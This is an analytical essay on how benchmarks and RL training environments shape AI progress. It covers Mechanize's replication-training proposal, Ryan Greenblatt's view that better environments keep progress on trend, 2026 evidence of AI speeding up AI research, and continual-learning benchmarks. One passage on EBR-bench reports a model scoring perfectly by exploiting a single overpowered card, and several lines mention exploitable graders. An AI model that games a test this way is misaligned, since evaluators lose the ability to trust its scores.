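Benchmarks also affect which problems researchers choose. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, quote Recht's comparison of machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm that settles on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores the rest. They think this selection has sometimes delayed better ideas. Around 2000, researchers turned away from neural networks because support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural machine translation existed in an early form by 1997, but older statistical systems dominated until the 2010s. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking led the field to focus on ever-larger deep learning models, at the expense of problems such as explaining what a model does.

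Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation. Early neural networks also lacked the compute and data that later made them competitive, so benchmarks can explain only part of the delay. Still, if researchers favor work where they can measure gains, skills without a good benchmark should improve more slowly.

Continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after deployment, may be one of them. A realistic test would follow a model through weeks of work in one office and check whether its fiftieth sales report was better than its first. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and researchers who wait weeks for each score can't make many rounds of improvements. On this view, a good benchmark would help continual learning catch up.

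The evidence for this is thin. Researchers have had small continual-learning benchmarks for years, mostly ones that test whether a network can learn several image-classification tasks in a row without forgetting the earlier ones, but the underlying problem remains. Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, lists models' tendency to forget when retrained on new data among the few things researchers can reliably predict about deep learning. A better benchmark would attract effort and show which ideas help, but continual learning may be lagging mainly because nobody has found a method that works well.

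### Fast saturation and the choice of hard tasks

New benchmarks saturate quickly, which supporters of the first argument can cite as evidence. Developers do care about these scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But benchmarks would saturate quickly even if they had no effect on research, because their makers choose tasks just beyond what current models can do.

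Benchmarks can saturate quickly even when they have no effect on capability gains. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose that capability rises by two units a year for reasons unrelated to benchmarks, and that somebody publishes a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty three units above the best current model. The best model scores about 5% at first, 27% after one year, 73% after two and 95% after three, even though nobody trained for the benchmark. Another benchmark published in year three, again three units above the best model, would follow the same path. If people keep replacing their tests this way, steady progress appears as a series of steep curves, each starting when the last one ends.

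The way benchmark makers select questions can even make models appear to improve when they haven't. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, chose five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong. Models answer partly at random. If each of the five had a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, all five would still miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the question could enter the test. A new model of exactly the same ability would then get it right 30% of the time, and so would seem better than the older five.

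To show that a benchmark caused a gain, researchers would need to find that the skill it measures improved faster after the benchmark was published than similar skills nobody was measuring. A high score on the benchmark is not enough evidence, even if the score rose quickly.

A steady supply of harder questions does not guarantee further progress either. Some researchers have tried dynamic benchmarks, in which people collect examples that fool the current model, developers train on them, and the cycle repeats. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress with this method can stall after a few rounds.

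### Mechanize's argument that tasks are the bottleneck

ImageNet gave researchers a goal and a million images to train on. Benchmarks for AI agents typically contain only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a post on a researcher's personal site, calls enough to measure a model but nowhere near enough to train one. Mechanize wants to supply the missing training tasks.

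Mechanize has a financial interest in this argument, because it sells environments to leading AI labs and earns more if they believe that environments are what they lack. Its three founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, previously worked at Epoch AI. Its backers include Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When they announced the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said it aimed to fully automate the economy and put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total pay of the world's workers.

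In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) try to explain why engineers still had to supervise AI models closely. The models already beat most software engineers on narrow coding tasks, and developers trained them on more data than any person sees in a lifetime. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu accept that today's learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain, but they think the history of AI favours methods that use large amounts of compute and data over clever hand-made designs. They therefore attribute the weakness of AI agents to a shortage of data. Even with enough compute, they write, nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980.

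For office work and software engineering, the missing data is practice on realistic jobs. The founders expected developers to begin with recordings of professionals at work. A model trained on these would succeed at some tasks, so RL would have successes to reinforce. Developers could then use more compute to improve the model's skills by running RL in detailed copies of the workplace. The founders considered the environments of 2025 far too crude for this. Many had no internet access, some lacked basic features such as search in the chat program, and most didn't let more than two agents work together. Simple environments had been good enough while agents were weak, but the founders expected a severe shortage of realistic ones soon.

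The founders also expect richer environments to produce continual learning. With enough varied practice, they argue, a model would learn how to learn on the job, and developers could then let it improve from its successes and failures at work. This contradicts the idea that continual learning needs a new algorithm. They offer no experiment to support their view, and their main evidence is an analogy with GPT-3.

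### The analogy with GPT-3

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a language model on general text and then tuned it separately for each job, such as translation or answering questions. GPT-3 could do many of these jobs after seeing a few examples in its instructions, and it often beat the specially tuned models. OpenAI achieved this mainly by training a much larger model on much more text. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that RL was still at the earlier stage, because developers tuned models on a few environments and the resulting skills broke down outside them. They predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

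They estimate how much practice this would take. By their count, DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each, that is 50,000 hours of human work, or about six years without a break. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Frontier developers were using roughly a thousand times as many for pretraining, so an RL run of that size would need about 6,000 years of tasks, which the founders round up to 10,000. They compare this to the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

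The founders call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is sensitive to its inputs. Their years count all 24 hours of each day, so 6,000 of them equal about 26,000 working years of 2,000 hours. DeepSeek's first RL run could have used at most 333,000 different questions (32 in each of 10,400 steps), and using that number would roughly halve the total. The calculation also assumes that a model will always use the same amount of compute per hour of human work. A model that used ten times as much, because it was larger or reasoned for longer, would need only a tenth as many tasks to use up the same compute budget.

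Even so, this is far more than anyone is known to have built. A thousand times 50,000 hours is about six million eight-hour tasks, roughly 250 times as many as the coding tasks DeepSeek had for V3.2. At $1,000 a task, they would cost about $6 billion.

The analogy is less useful for predicting what the practice would achieve. GPT-3's training text covered nearly every subject people write about, while the tasks easiest to produce in large numbers are mostly in coding and mathematics. Pretraining also gives a model feedback on every token, whereas an attempt at a day-long task may receive only one score. Training on a million environments might produce a model that has a million separate skills, or one that can pick up new work in general. The only way to find out is to train models on increasing numbers of environments and test them on unfamiliar ones.

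### Replication training

Nobody could commission six million day-long tasks by hand at an acceptable quality, so Barnett and colleagues propose making them from existing software. In what they call replication training, the builder takes a finished program, such as a small tool that encrypts files, and writes a detailed specification of what it does. The model must then write a program that meets the specification. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and checks that they behave identically.

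Having models replicate existing software removes much of the work of building a task. The original program serves as the reference solution, so no blind solve is needed. Finished software is plentiful, so the tasks can grow from tiny tools to websites, professional programs and games. The founders think large replication tasks would also train habits that models lacked in 2025. To reproduce a 10,000-line encryption tool exactly, for example, a model has to read long instructions closely, notice its own mistakes and keep going after setbacks.

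Good tests still take considerable engineering, as the founders admit. A grader can try only some of the possible inputs, so a faulty copy may pass. Contamination is another risk. If the original program's code is public, it may have been in the model's pretraining data, and the model could reproduce it partly from memory.

More basically, replication is limited to work that somebody has already finished. A grader could check a pivot-table task against the totals in a company's old sales report, but the report doesn't record what the manager asked for, what the analyst knew about the business or which other layouts would have been just as good. Much of an analyst's skill lies in working these things out. In software, too, deciding what to build is often harder than building it, and a replication task specifies what to build in advance.

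The gap is large when measured against the founders' account of full automation. They consider software engineering fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with that expertise. An AI system would have to follow vague requests from customers who don't know exactly what they want, write code that others can maintain, and avoid early design decisions that are hard to reverse. Erdil and colleagues say that developers need to grade these abilities before they can train or trust them. A grader that compares behaviour can't do this, because it gives the same score to a clean program and an unreadable one if their outputs match.

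The founders doubt replication training will be enough. They describe it as a bridge to some later method, and expect models trained this way to remain weak at management and at planning outside software. They also think software engineering may be among the last office jobs to disappear completely, though AI will write most code long before then. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that Barnett expected AI capable of any computer-based job to take 10 to 20 years, and that Besiroglu and Erdil expected 20 to 30. So someone can believe environments are the bottleneck and still expect full automation to take decades.

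### Is the supply of tasks really the limit?

Part of Mechanize's argument has held up well. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the labs were focusing on increasing compute for RL and that this was producing major gains. The people who build tasks also say that good ones are scarce.

But a scarce input is a bottleneck only if spending more on it would speed progress more than spending the same money on something else. The labs' budgets don't show whether this is true of environments. Labs may spend little on them because they see little benefit in having more, or because they can't find enough good ones, since carefully checked tasks are harder to buy in bulk than compute.

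The shortage also depends on the learning algorithm. People become competent engineers without thousands of years of practice, so an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer tasks. The founders bet that more practice will come sooner than a better algorithm. If the better algorithm comes first, developers could relieve the shortage without building many more environments.

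## The case that better environments only keep progress on trend

In an essay that Redwood Research published in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that better environments would help AI keep improving at about its existing rate, but probably wouldn't make it improve faster. He was answering people who thought developers had so far scaled up RL on poor environments, and that capabilities would jump once they had good ones. Greenblatt agrees with Mechanize that good environments are valuable and hard to get in bulk, but disagrees about what will happen as developers get more of them.

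He mostly had in mind the trend in software engineering tasks that a model carries out by itself. Staying on that trend would still mean fast progress. Extending it from 2025 implied that within three years, models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

### How a large advance can leave the trend unchanged

Greenblatt thinks a steady trend is the sum of many advances, some of them large. Earlier progress depended on large advances too, and it would have slowed without new ones. People inside an AI company who see such an advance firsthand often expect it to speed everything up. But it is normal for a promising idea to be close to working, and Greenblatt would worry about the trend if none were.

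He also thinks that better environments already produced a substantial part of the gains of late 2024 and 2025. Someone who extends the trend is therefore already assuming that environments will keep improving, and would count that improvement twice by adding a further boost for it.

Spending on environments also takes money and staff away from other work. Suppose a lab moves $100 million from pretraining research to environments. If the environments bring six weeks of progress and the pretraining research would have brought five, the lab ends up one week ahead, even though the people who built the environments can truthfully say they produced six weeks of progress.

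This argument works only if the two projects have similar returns. If the pretraining research would have brought just one week, the lab gains five weeks overall, and environments were the bottleneck. Greenblatt accepts that this is possible, but calls it a fairly specific hypothesis with little public evidence.

Some readers doubted the reasoning. In the comments on the Redwood Research essay, one compared it to the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information. This reader was sceptical because AI companies are short of people and of chances to test ideas, so they may be slow to move money to where it does the most good. Another pointed out that METR's time horizon trend was noisy and covered only about two years, whereas Moore's law had decades of data behind it. The second reader still agreed with Greenblatt's conclusion, and thought a slowdown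 by 2027 more likely than a speed-up.

Greenblatt allows for breaks in the trend. He counts perhaps two massive ones in roughly the last 20 years: deep learning at scale, starting with AlexNet, and possibly large-scale pretraining on text, starting with OpenAI's GPT-1. That is about one a decade, though he could also accept one every seven years or one every 20. If such breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one in any three years is about 26% at one a decade (1 − *e*^−0.3), and between 14% and 35% across his range. Better environments could cause the next break, but so could many other things. He thinks RL and reasoning models probably pushed 2025 progress only somewhat above trend.

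### Why he still expects quality to matter

Greenblatt still expects the quality of environments to drive a substantial part of progress for a year or two and perhaps longer, although he guesses it won't be the largest factor. He thinks a lab could reasonably spend the same order of magnitude on each environment as on the compute used to train on it. A reader of the Redwood Research blog thought Greenblatt's estimate of that compute cost was 10 to 100 times too low. If so, it would make sense to spend even more on each environment.

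Greenblatt guessed that actual spending would be lower, about a tenth of what labs spend on RL compute, because compute is easier to buy quickly.

Builders also learn what makes an environment good, so the same money buys better environments and the same compute trains a better model. Greenblatt thinks this learning might account for most of the improvement in quality, more than higher spending does. But he expects it to carry over to models several years later less well than other research does, presumably because stronger models need new tasks and graders.

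### Three reasons to expect a jump

Greenblatt's critics replied that companies had only recently begun to take environments seriously, so the trend up to 2025 reflected little of the benefit from better environments. He answered that companies would divert the extra effort from other work that was nearly as useful, as in the $100 million example.

One reader supported the critics by pointing out that after OpenAI showed what a chatbot could do, Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up and Google more than two years. If labs take about as long to learn RL with checkable answers, they would start doing it well only in 2026 or 2027, and earlier results would be little evidence of what good RL can achieve. The objection is reasonable, but the analogy is loose because it concerns how long rivals took to copy a leader, and the trend at the frontier depends mainly on the leader.

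The argument is harder to test against Greenblatt's trend when it concerns office work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a model could become much more useful in an office without a matching jump in its time horizon. Another reader raised the possibility that models might suddenly become far more valuable to businesses once developers have proper interfaces to programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Photoshop. The reader doubted this would happen, because spreadsheet integrations already existed and were gradually improving. Greenblatt agreed that revenue is less predictable than capabilities.

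Fixing mistakes in training runs is another possible source of sudden gains. Companies make these mistakes because they keep moving to larger computer clusters and new methods, and they get only one or a few attempts at their largest runs. Greenblatt expects the mistakes to continue as companies scale up. He estimates that even if fixing them helped as much as quadrupling compute, the gain would be only about half a year of progress. He doubts it could be larger, since a lab with such serious problems could train at a quarter of the scale until it solved them.

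The third possibility was a breakthrough in checking answers. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs in ordinary language. A simple program can't grade such proofs, so people inferred that OpenAI had found a better way to check answers. That would matter for environments, because a reliable grader is often the hardest part of a task to build.

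Greenblatt thought the advance in grading proofs was probably real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Software tests already check whether a program works, so a better grader adds little, except perhaps for qualities such as clean code. Google DeepMind had done about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the same advance. His estimate applies only to software, and a better grader could be worth much more for office work, where builders often have to rely on a rubric because no test exists.

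### AI that builds its own environments

The most important objection is that models and environments can improve each other in a feedback loop. A model that programs well can help copy a spreadsheet application, fill it with sales records and write graders for the tasks. Developers can then train a better model on the result, and that model can build harder environments more quickly, so human builders no longer limit the supply.

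Such a loop could make growth superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A time horizon that doubles every six months grows exponentially. Now suppose that better models build better environments, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 6 months, the next 5.4 and the one after that 4.9. Five doublings take about 25 months instead of 30, and ten take 39 months instead of 60. In theory, any number of doublings would fit into 60 months, but a shortage of compute or something else would slow growth long before that.

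Greenblatt agrees that the loop could have this effect, through the same mechanism as AI automating AI research. But he expects it to build up gradually and didn't expect it to show up much in overall progress. In the example above, the first few doublings arrive only slightly early, which would be hard to notice in noisy data.

His main reason is that there is no obvious threshold at which models become useful for building environments. A model can help people build mediocre environments before it can build excellent ones alone, and he assumed this was already happening. SWE-rebench's machine-written installation instructions are an example. By the time models can do the whole job, they will already have sped up the process they replace.

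Environments are also only one input to progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress rises with the fifth root of the supply of good environments while other inputs stay fixed. Doubling the supply would then speed up progress by 15%, and a tenfold increase would speed it up by 58%.

Quality may be a further obstacle. Greenblatt wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 Redwood Research essay, that it isn't very easy to tell whether an RL environment is reasonable. He was unsure how much harm it would do if a fairly large share of environments were badly flawed. If it did little harm, models could produce environments in bulk with little checking, but if it did a lot, people would still have to look for the broken menus and exploitable graders that make environments expensive today.

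Cheap environments also have to teach the right skills. A reader suggested that Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates video-game worlds, might already make environments for less than the cost of an hour of developer time. Greenblatt replied that he was thinking mostly of software engineering and didn't think Genie mattered for that.

In September 2025, his rough guess was that in about three years models could build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, with people only offering suggestions. He reasoned that human engineers might need a few days to create a new class of environments, so a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.

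In *My picture of the present in AI* (Redwood Research, 2026), Greenblatt put the 80% horizon of the best internal models at a bit below two hours. Going from two hours to 24 takes about 3.6 doublings, which is about a year if the horizon doubles every three and a half months and a little over two years if it doubles every seven. At the faster pace, models would reach the 24-hour threshold in 2027. Greenblatt also expected substantial gains from partial automation before then, and one reader asked why, in that case, he didn't give the loop more weight.

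### What changed in 2026

AI took over much more of AI research in the year after Greenblatt's essay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

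Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed amount of work and done it instantly, the remaining 74% would have taken 74% of the time, so research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, and does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Greenblatt has been wary of larger claims, and in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast.

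OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Greenblatt thought people need about a few days to build a new class of environments. But judging whether an environment is good is not a well-defined task, and people at OpenAI still decide which ideas and results to pursue. The company expects overall progress to speed up by less than its figures for code and experiments imply.

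The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

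METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible, and the benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had announced in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one indicator in the company's private version implied a factor of 1.97.

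These findings make some kind of feedback loop more plausible than it was in 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But building environments is only one way Claude could be helping. METR gave no separate figures for the stages of training, so Claude's help with environments could account for much of the acceleration or very little.

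### What would refute the view

Greenblatt's view would be wrong if progress rose above trend and the rise could be traced to better environments. METR's estimate is some evidence for the first condition, at least for Anthropic. The estimate's baseline already includes the rapid gains of 2024 and most of 2025, so it suggests that progress has accelerated beyond the trend Greenblatt was extending.

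Whether recent progress counts as on trend depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, at about the time when developers turned to RL. Gains over the whole RL period are therefore above the earlier trend, but they look normal if the trend line starts in 2024.

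RL could also have sped up progress only temporarily but left a lasting gain. *METR Time Horizons* considers what would happen if the recent doubling time of three and a half months returned to the earlier seven. Two years at the faster rate would still leave models with time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have had. In that case, environments would have moved progress forward by about two years but would no longer be speeding it up, an outcome between Mechanize's view and Greenblatt's.

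Greenblatt's forecasts have missed in both directions. At the start of 2025 he gave too much weight to the chance that RL would push progress above trend. He then expected progress to be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025, partly because he thought RL had already delivered its easiest gains. Several models beat his expectations, and by early 2026 he expected progress that year to be considerably faster.

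That surprise counts against his forecast, but it doesn't identify the cause. He did come to think RL works better, partly because models did so well on large software tasks with easily checked results. He also expected much more training compute, mostly for pretraining, and better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on a long task. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, can help separate some of these causes. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. Practice in environments therefore can't directly explain a faster fall in pretraining loss.

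A lab could test whether a gain came from better environments by training copies of one pretrained model on its old and new environments, using the same algorithm and the same compute. A large difference would show that the new environments are better, which Greenblatt already expects. To refute him, the lab would also have to show that the money and staff used to build them would have achieved much less on other work.

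## The case that skill-by-skill training shows automation is far off

Mechanize and Greenblatt disagree about how much good environments will speed up AI, but both expect models to keep improving as developers buy more environments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes these purchases as a sign of how much models still lack. (He is one of Mechanize's investors, and not the Patel who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article.) He argues that it would be pointless to train models in advance on Excel, web browsers and every other application if they could soon learn on the job. If they can't, AI that does most office jobs is not close. He is therefore puzzled by people who are enthusiastic about this training and also expect broad automation within a few years.

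### Why people don't need a practice copy of Excel

A new analyst learns her employer's customer database by using it, asking colleagues and correcting her mistakes, without anyone building her a practice copy. Today's language models don't learn this way, because their weights stay fixed after release. A model loses what it works out during one job unless the software around it saves notes. Developers therefore try to guess which skills customers will want and train models in those skills beforehand.

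Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares skill-by-skill training to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge directly into code. Now specialists write out examples of their reasoning, and developers train models on them. Millidge took the amount of expert labour involved as a sign that models "still lack the critical core of learning", and he moved his forecasts slightly later as a result.

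Patel thinks robotics shows the same gap. With very little training, people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is already good enough. A program that learned as people do could run it too. Developers have no such program, so they have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

RL pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed believe that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned, according to a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). If they are right, no collection of simulated workplaces will ever be complete. They have a stake in this view, since they founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

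Patel still expects AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs within a decade or two. He believes its effects will be larger than most people think, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned. He predicted that in 2026 labs would probably release something they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

### What the spending shows

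Patel's dilemma depends on what "soon" means. A lab buys environments for its next few models, so even if it expects models to learn on the job in three years, a $300,000 copy of Slack is still a sensible purchase if it makes the model more useful to customers until then. A lab that doesn't know when continual learning will arrive also has reason to keep buying, in case it takes a long time. Advance training might also keep much of its value, just as an analyst who already knows Excel learns a company's own spreadsheets faster than one who doesn't.

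The purchases are therefore good evidence that the models of 2025 learned poorly on the job, but weak evidence about the models of 2030. Patel's other claim, that automation isn't close without on-the-job learning, depends on how much of a job people have to learn after they start it, not on what labs buy.

### The laboratory slide

Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook deep learning problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the reply missed what makes people valuable, which is that they can learn such tasks from a few corrections. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so a model might need to be trained on this laboratory's slides, and then trained again for the laboratory's next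 small task. Building a custom training pipeline for each task would cost more than it saved.

Even making a pivot table of revenue by region can take local knowledge. The Excel commands are the same everywhere, but the analyst may need to know that this company counts Turkey as part of Europe, that the March figures are wrong until the finance team corrects them, and that the sales director wants returns left out. An outsider building a training environment is unlikely to know any of this, and some of it will have changed by next quarter. Patel thinks people rely on judgment and local knowledge a hundred times a day, and that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job.

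The argument depends mainly on how much of a job people have to learn at their particular workplace. If nearly all of the job is the same across workplaces, developers can train models to do it once and sell them everywhere. But if much of it is specific to each workplace, models will keep needing human help until they can learn those parts themselves.

The slide task may be easier than Patel suggests. The biologist could show a model 20 labelled dots, as she would show a new assistant. If the model then did as well as the assistant, nobody would need a training pipeline. A coding agent might also build the pipeline in an afternoon, which would change Patel's cost comparison. Tasks are harder when nobody can write the knowledge down or demonstrate it quickly.

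### Training once, and training a researcher

Some people reply to Patel that on-the-job learning would be wasteful even if models were good at it, because a million copies of a model would each have to learn Excel, while the developer can teach it once. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers and terminals. Avoiding this repetition is a good reason to buy environments whatever one expects of continual learning, so the spending is weaker evidence for his conclusion. The reply doesn't address the sales director's view of returns.

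Developers might also collect lessons from models at work. Patel describes Millidge's suggestion that agents do many different jobs and a central model learn from all of them. He expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less. Pooling also doesn't help with lessons that apply to only one client, and that client may not want to share them.

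Others reply that instead of automating office work directly, labs only need to train an AI researcher, since a million copies of it can then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel finds this very implausible, because people have worked on the problem for most of a century and the automated researcher would lack learning abilities that children have. He adds that if this were the labs' plan, they wouldn't need to teach models to make PowerPoint slides.

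The point about PowerPoint is weak, since labs can pursue automated research and sell office software at the same time. His comparison with children is also weaker now, because a model can evidently do a lot of AI research without learning as a child does. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Research may suit a model with fixed weights fairly well, because the code and results of each experiment are in files that the model can read before the next one. This doesn't show that such models will find a good method for continual learning, which may be much harder than most of the work they now lead.

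### Can a long context replace lasting learning?

Patel put the question to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei called the difference between human and machine learning an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He placed in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given, somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning.

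That text is the model's context, and it can include instructions, documents and a record of the model's own actions. Some models can take in a million tokens at once, or very roughly 750,000 words, so a company could include manuals, old reports and months of corrections. When the context is full, the software replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. The model can also keep notes in files. None of this changes the model's weights, but if the model puts Turkey under Europe on Friday, the employer has no reason to care whether it learned to do so or read a note.

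If Mechanize's founders are right that varied practice teaches models how to learn, newer models should gain more from experience within a job than older ones did. Larger models or better pretraining could produce the same pattern, so seeing it would support their view without proving it.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI designed a benchmark, EBR-bench, to find out whether models improve with practice. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham (2026) had models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness and completing objectives. They chose an obscure game so that models were unlikely to know good strategies from training, and one with little spatial reasoning so that poor vision wouldn't explain low scores. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take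 dozens. Each model had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played 10 or 30 times. Models were encouraged to take notes and told to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their playthroughs.

The scores stayed flat. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained far below an expert player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

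Poor tactics were the main reason. Damage (called fatigue in this game) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A player making random moves loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds.

The models also experimented too little. A player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Decks fall into 32 broad types, and the models could use four-fifths of their playthroughs to try them out. Yet every model used its most-used type in at least half of those trial playthroughs, and some used no other type.

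Ou and Burnham then gave the models a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice, and scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Poor note-taking was therefore only part of the problem, because the models also made limited use of good notes. A later Epoch AI guide with more specific instructions helped more.

Newer models overturned the main result within about three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better test of learning, introduced in late July. A model completes one run with eight or more practice playthroughs followed by two scored ones, and another run with only two scored playthroughs. Its learning score is its best score with practice minus its best score without. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, almost a quarter of the maximum,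 and other leading models had gained two or three.

GPT-6 Astra reached higher scores, but these are weaker evidence of learning, since a model can also score well by being good at the game from the start. It got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Benjamin Ou's Epoch AI staff page. Epoch AI later banned the card because it wants to measure more than the discovery of a single trick. But the best human player had used the same card, and an employee who found such a shortcut at work would probably get credit for it.

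EBR-bench still has limits as a measure of on-the-job learning. Software settings can affect scores as much as practice does. Changing when compaction happens moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, thought the set-up made models look worse at learning than they are. It found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and it recommended making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-keeping part of the skill it is testing.

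Epoch AI also paid people to learn the game under similar conditions, and the best completed all 21 objectives. Their learning scores aren't directly comparable with the models' because Epoch AI measured people's improvement from their first two playthroughs, which the players knew wouldn't count. That may exaggerate how much they learned. The results do favour Patel in one respect, because up to September, giving models 18 playthroughs instead of 10 had little effect, while people can keep improving for dozens.

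Models have improved even faster at ARC-AGI-3, a set of short, unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal. GPT-5.5 scored below 1%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. So models can work out new rules quickly, and keeping their earlier reasoning seems to help a lot. But short games don't test whether models can build up knowledge over months.

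### Experience in work-like tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Patel's idea of local knowledge. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. A model that remembers these quirks can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the table names and some formats change, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

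To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history left in its context, had an average gain of 25.4% across the six tasks. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to keep a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 8.6% with ACE, an elaborate memory system that cost more than three times as much to run. Another memory system, Mem0, did about as well as the full history, so memory software isn't always a handicap.

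Keeping everything in context worked about as well as any other method but missed most of the possible gain, though even a person might not reach the maximum. The systems often held on to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them. That would be a serious fault in an office, where the right answer can change from one quarter to the next.

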